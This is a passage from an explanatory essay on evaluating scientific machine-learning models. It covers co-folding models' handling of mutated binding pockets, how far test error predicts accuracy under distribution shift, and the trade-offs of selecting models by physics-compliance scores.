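Most of the altered proteins have no measured structure, and some may tolerate their mutations. Feldman and colleagues accept that a protein might tolerate a few mutations, but consider this very unlikely across 200 proteins with 20% to 70% of their residues deliberately disrupted. That seems right, but a protein that no longer folds has no single correct structure, so the only suitable output would be low confidence. On average, AlphaFold 3 did not give low confidence when 20% of residues were disrupted.

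Measurements support the criticism on a smaller scale. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predicted and measured changes after single mutations and found that AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 had limited accuracy, particularly for strongly disruptive mutations. *CONFIDE* (2025) describes a mutation, A428D, that stops the drug fenebrutinib from binding to its target. In a conventional model of the mutant protein, the new side chain blocks the drug, but Boltz-1's structure shows no significant obstruction.

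A more basic defence is that co-folding models are trained on complexes that exist, with almost no examples of failed binding, and always place the ligand somewhere. Their output is therefore best read as a prediction of where the molecule would sit if it binds. This makes it reasonable to keep ATP in a pocket of glycines, but doesn't justify forcing it in among 11 phenylalanine rings, because a pose with overlapping atoms is physically impossible. A drug designer who takes a confident pose as a sign that the molecule binds can also still be misled.

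### A model that can predict weaker binding

Boltz-2 also estimates how strongly a ligand binds, so its output can show a loss of binding, which a predicted pose alone cannot. Suenaga and Okimoto (2026), in *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states*, tested it on mutations that make cancers resistant to drugs. The predicted and measured changes in potency had a correlation of 0.72. This is the best evidence here that a co-folding model responds sensibly to changes in the binding pocket.

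However, the predicted changes were too small. One mutation in the protein ABL1 made the drug dasatinib about 2,100 times less potent, but Boltz-2 predicted it would be only 63 times less potent. Its training data may also have included measurements of these well-known drugs.

Other tests of Boltz-2 were less favourable. *BoltzOmics* (2026) found that Boltz-2's predictions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.76 with measured binding for natural proteins but only 0.48 to 0.60 for mutants, though it still did better than the docking programs. Bret and colleagues found that Boltz-2's division of molecules into active and inactive did not change after key mutations in the binding site, or in some cases even after the target protein was swapped for another.

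These findings can be compatible, because a prediction can shift in the right direction but too little to change the classification. Suenaga and Okimoto count a drug as binding if a concentration below 1 micromolar halves the enzyme's activity. A mutation in the protein EGFR raised this concentration for osimertinib from 0.0045 to 3.8 micromolar. Boltz-2 predicted a rise from 0.045 to 0.48 micromolar, which would still count as binding. Such small shifts cannot explain why swapping the whole protein sometimes made no difference.

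It is also unclear what kind of similarity to their training data Boltz-2 and similar models rely on. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* (2026) found that Boltz-2 was better at identifying molecules that bind when they resembled compounds in ChEMBL, a database that supplied much of its training data. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that another model, Nesso-1, was more accurate for familiar protein families but not for familiar ligands. Recall of training data does not explain every prediction, though. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) describes a case in which ChEMBL had swapped a ligand's measurements for two proteins, and Boltz-2 did not repeat the error despite having trained on it.

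### Physical corrections and newer models

Boltz-1x adds physics-inspired terms to Boltz-1 during structure generation to steer atoms away from overlaps and other impossible arrangements. Škrinjar and colleagues found that it fixed most of the invalid poses, but it predicted no more poses correctly than Boltz-1, and its success still depended on similarity to the training data. The added terms mainly correct the geometry of the output, so they could remove the overlaps in the packed CDK2 pocket and still leave ATP beside it. The comparison used only natural complexes, however, so it doesn't show how Boltz-1x responds to altered ones.

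More training data did not solve the problem either. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more database entries than Boltz-1. More of the test complexes therefore resembled something in its training data, but it did not seem to do better on the unfamiliar ones. *Pearl* (2025) introduces a newer co-folding model and reports that this model and Boltz-2 both put an inhibitor of a coronavirus enzyme in the wrong part of the binding site, one that other inhibitors occupy in the training data.

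Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, estimated how often Boltz-2 would generate each possible structure, including very rare ones. In experiments, the tiny protein chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time, but Boltz-2 would generate a structure outside the folded state only 0.0025% of the time. If these frequencies followed the Boltzmann distribution, the model would overestimate the stability of the folded state by about 10 kT.

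Boltz-2 did respond correctly when another molecule occupied a pocket. The enzyme p38α has two pockets that can hold the ligand 4-FPP. With 4-FPP alone, the model put it in the main pocket 99.97% of the time. When Hasyim added a second drug that binds in the main pocket, the model put 4-FPP in the other pocket, 33 Å away, 99.99% of the time. Boltz-2 may have learned that two molecules cannot share a space, or it may have recognised the combination, because its training data included both poses and a structure with 4-FPP and a closely related drug in the same arrangement.

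## How far test error can guide the choice of a model

Test error has practical advantages over every test of physics. It needs no baseline and no decision about which law matters most, and two teams with the same test set can compare their results directly. Choosing by test error also led to a good model in several cases, including the radar networks and the Swiss flat. The main doubt is whether a low error on familiar data means a low error after a distribution shift. Most of the evidence on this comes from image classification, where researchers have tested thousands of models on the same data.

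### Thousands of models close to a line

The strongest support for choosing a model by test error comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), whose *Accuracy on the Line* covered more than 3,000 models. They trained many kinds of image classifier, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each one on both held-out images from the same source as the training images and shifted images, such as photos from wildlife cameras at new sites.

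Accuracy, the share of images classified correctly, usually fell on the shifted images, but the models' ranking by accuracy barely changed. The table shows how well a straight line fitted the relationship between accuracy on the unshifted images and accuracy on the shifted ones.

| Training images | Shifted images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten classes) | A new collection made in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
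| ImageNet (a large photo collection) | A new collection made in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras at new sites | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new sites | 63 | 0.536 |

The fits use a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model of two classes. Suppose the features that separate the classes are only 70% as strong in the new data, and the rest of the shift has a random direction unrelated to anything the classifiers learned. If there are many features, a linear classifier with 97.7% accuracy drops to about 91.9%, which still puts it ahead of one that drops from 84.1% to about 75.8%.

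The argument fails if the shift is related to what a classifier has learned. A fault in the second wind sensor is such a shift, because it ruins the predictions of model B (3x₁ − x₂) but doesn't affect those of model A (2x₁).

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) also supports using test error to choose a model. Of the measures it reports on familiar data, classification error best predicted error on shifted data. Error on other shifted data sets predicted it even better.

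### When the more accurate model does worse

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions, including Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to train models to detect tumours. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from hospitals in the training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the same images. They took ten trained networks, retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, and saved a version after each of ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with slightly higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern disappeared when they pooled all the networks and kept only the final versions, which may explain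 why earlier studies missed it. They found similar patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other data sets.

A model with lower test error can do worse on other data when the training data favour a shortcut, as with the ink marks around skin lesions. Relying more on the shortcut reduces error on familiar data but increases it where the shortcut misleads.

Two papers from 2025 argue that such reversals are more common than the straight lines suggest. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues) derives the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on misleading features, and shows that the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks show the line, so the paper concludes that they do not test for this reliance. This is a good reason not to treat the line as proof of safety, but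 it doesn't show how often a model in use will meet a harmful shift.

The other paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), argues that averaging over all the test data can hide cases where models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse on new data. The researchers trained 1,800 models to detect abnormal chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a new hospital system. Across the models, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on the new images had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched the new images for a subset with a negative correlation, and found one of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, where it was −0.60. The models that were more accurate on familiar images must therefore have done much better than the others on the remaining 23%.

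The researchers chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another, so the negative correlation is less likely to be a lucky result of searching so many images. Random subsets also kept the positive correlation. The size of the subset varied greatly, and in a set of drawings and photos it was only 6%. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. A correlation of −0.60 supports only the weaker claim that the higher-scoring models tended to do worse.

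Developers cannot yet rely on methods that predict a model's performance on shifted data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested such methods and found that they failed where misleading features were strongly linked to the correct answer. Test accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how easily software can detect unfamiliar inputs to a model. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which compared 56 image classifiers, detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

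### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network 50 times, changing only the random seed. Test accuracy on ordinary photos was nearly identical across the networks, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. They then stress-tested the networks on corrupted versions of the photos. On heavily pixelated photos, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary photos was at best weakly related to its accuracy on corrupted ones.

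Using a larger network pretrained on many more images did not remove the problem. Over 30 training runs, the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 0.8 points on pixelated photos, but it was 1.9 points on low-contrast photos, compared with 0.8 for the smaller network on the same low-contrast photos.

The same paper describes 1,000 genetic risk scores for eye pressure, each using a different selection from groups of near-duplicate genetic variants. The scores had similar errors on British test subjects. The rank correlation between their performance on these subjects and on people from other backgrounds was only 0.135, so using test error to choose a score for the other groups would have been little better than choosing at random.

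Outside knowledge can help, as an epidemic model used by D'Amour and colleagues shows. Early case counts cannot separate the transmission rate from the length of infection, and they found that the model's answer depended on the infectious period the fitting algorithm started from. Epidemiologists can instead estimate the infectious period from patients, then use the growth in cases to determine the transmission rate.

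These results are compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found, because the models in that study ranged from poor to excellent. Suppose that, across a large set of models, accuracy on familiar data has a standard deviation of 10 points, and accuracy on shifted data rises by one point for each point of familiar accuracy, with an R² of 0.98. The scatter around the line is then about 1.4 points. Among models whose familiar accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the same scatter reduces R² to about 0.11. Test error is therefore useful for eliminating bad models but much less useful for choosing among the best few.

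Engineers often have to choose between models whose test errors are almost equal. The ten small networks for turbine A, for example, had almost the same error but very different physics scores.

### Three rules for choosing among five models

When test errors are close, a compliance score can help, but the result depends on how the engineer combines it with test error. The table shows five invented turbine models, with errors in kilowatts and a compliance score from 0 to 1. The last two columns show each model's error in later, unfamiliar weather, which the engineer doesn't know when choosing. One column is for when the physics-based baseline behind the score is right, and the other is for when the baseline leaves out a real effect that the low-scoring models have learned.

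| Model | Test error | Compliance score | Later error if the baseline is right | Later error if the baseline is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 0.55 | 60 | 32 |
| Q | 31 | 0.82 | 42 | 38 |
| R | 32 | 0.95 | 36 | 44 |
| S | 34 | 0.97 | 37 | 46 |
| T | 45 | 1.00 | 46 | 60 |

Three reasonable rules choose three different models:

| Rule | Choice | Later error if the baseline is right | Later error if the baseline is wrong |
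|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest test error | P | 60 | 32 |
| Lowest test error among models scoring at least 0.80 | Q | 42 | 38 |
| Lowest value of test error + 20 × (1 − score) | R | 36 | 44 |

The weighted sum leads to the best choice if the baseline is right, because P then relies on a shortcut. But if the baseline is wrong, P has learned something true and the engineer should have ignored the score. The test errors and scores are the same in both cases, so the engineer cannot use them to tell whether the baseline is right. Letzgus and Müller had this problem with turbine A, where the most accurate network scored low against a poor baseline.

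A badly set threshold can also lead to a poor choice. A threshold of 0.50 excludes nothing, so the engineer chooses P again. A threshold of 0.98 leaves only T, which has by far the highest test error and might be little more than a copy of the baseline. Even raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 replaces Q with R, so random variation of a few hundredths in the score could determine which one is chosen.

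The weight in the weighted sum sets how many kilowatts of error count as much as a given loss in the compliance score. With a weight of 20, a loss of 0.1 in the score counts as much as 2 kW of extra error. The rule picks P when the weight is below 3.7. As the weight rises, it picks Q, then R, then S from 100 and T from about 370. Anyone who sets the weight after seeing the table can therefore justify any of the five models.

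A threshold works best for a law without exceptions. A heating model that responds in the wrong direction should be rejected however accurate it is, but a weighted sum lets high accuracy offset the wrong response. The eSEN results suggest that developers of potentials can likewise require a model to pass the energy conservation test before they compare test errors. If the baseline is in doubt, a low threshold that removes only clear failures is safer than a high one.

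Adding a second measure does not always improve the choice. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested image models on new combinations of familiar attributes. It compared three ways of choosing a model: accuracy on familiar combinations, accuracy on one held-out combination, and a weighted mix of the two. Accuracy on familiar combinations was usually the best guide, though the models chosen this way were on average 9.26 points less accurate than the best ones available. One held-out combination may be a poor sample of the others.

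Engineers also can't copy a threshold from another field, because the scores measure different things. R²_phys is based on correlations, the heating test checks signs, and the energy test measures drift. Robotics has a similar problem. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) describes a literature whose terms and methods are so fragmented that it is difficult to assess. Few studies systematically compare ways of building in physics, which can include energy conservation, friction and motor limits. A robot model can respect one of these and violate another, so anyone designing a common score would have to decide how much each one counts.

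### When developers train for the score

A compliance score is most informative if nobody used it to build the model. Once training rewards the score, the training algorithm can raise it through changes that leave the physics wrong. For example, the penalty on the Swiss heating network made wrong responses smaller without correcting their signs.

The swirl model, whose force error pushes a particle anticlockwise, shows how a fix can make a model pass a test without removing the error. Suppose its developer is judged on energy drift and adds a step that slows the particle slightly on each lap, so that its energy stays constant and the model passes. The false force still strengthens anticlockwise motion relative to clockwise motion, so a particle that should swing back and forth along a straight line will be moving in a near-circle after about 50 laps. Because the energy no longer drifts, the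 developer would need a different test to find the false force.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many models has a similar, usually weaker effect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for removing shortcuts from classifiers and chose their settings by average accuracy across groups of validation examples, including rare groups in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In all but one data set, those rare groups had only two examples each. The chosen models did much worse on the test data than on the validation data, and for more complex shortcuts the wrong settings sometimes had the best validation score.

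Luck partly explains how a model can fit test data well yet learn relationships that contradict physics. A model that guesses between two classes has a one-in-four chance of getting two test examples right. If a developer tries 20 such models, and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 99.7%.

Developers can protect a physics test as they would a test set, by keeping it out of both training and model selection. Physicists do something similar in blind analysis, where they hide the final result from themselves until they have settled on the method.

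### Why no test can confirm the mechanism

A model could pass every available test and still have the wrong mechanism. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, call a model misspecified if no setting of its adjustable numbers matches the process that produced the data, including its hidden causes. Tests can check only whether the model reproduces the observed data. The researchers conclude that no diagnostic can confirm that a model is correctly specified, because it may be "producing the right distributions through the wrong process".

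Intervention tests can distinguish between rules that agree on all the recorded data, but they cover only the changes that somebody thought to try. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, although it rarely shows what caused the failure. If a turbine model disagrees with the records, the cause could be the model, a sensor or the way the operator selected the data.

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues therefore recommend using several tests with different weaknesses, but warn that more tests also produce more false alarms. If 14 independent tests each wrongly fail a good model 5% of the time, a good model has a 51% chance of failing at least one.

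In a closure test, researchers generate artificial data from a known law and check whether their method recovers it. The simulated planets served a similar purpose. A closure test can expose a faulty method, but it is less useful when the real law is largely unknown.

Another suggestion is to split data along physical boundaries, such as energy ranges or separate experiments, instead of at random. Cosmologists do this when they fit a model to radiation from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang and use it to predict the universe's later expansion. The predicted expansion rate disagrees with direct measurements, and physicists still debate whether the cause is new physics or a measurement problem.

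A wind engineer could similarly train a model on moderate winds and test it on storms. A shortcut that works only in moderate winds would then raise the test error. This approach requires records from conditions different enough to expose the fault. The split between cold and warm years in California was not enough to reveal the river network's wrong response to warming.
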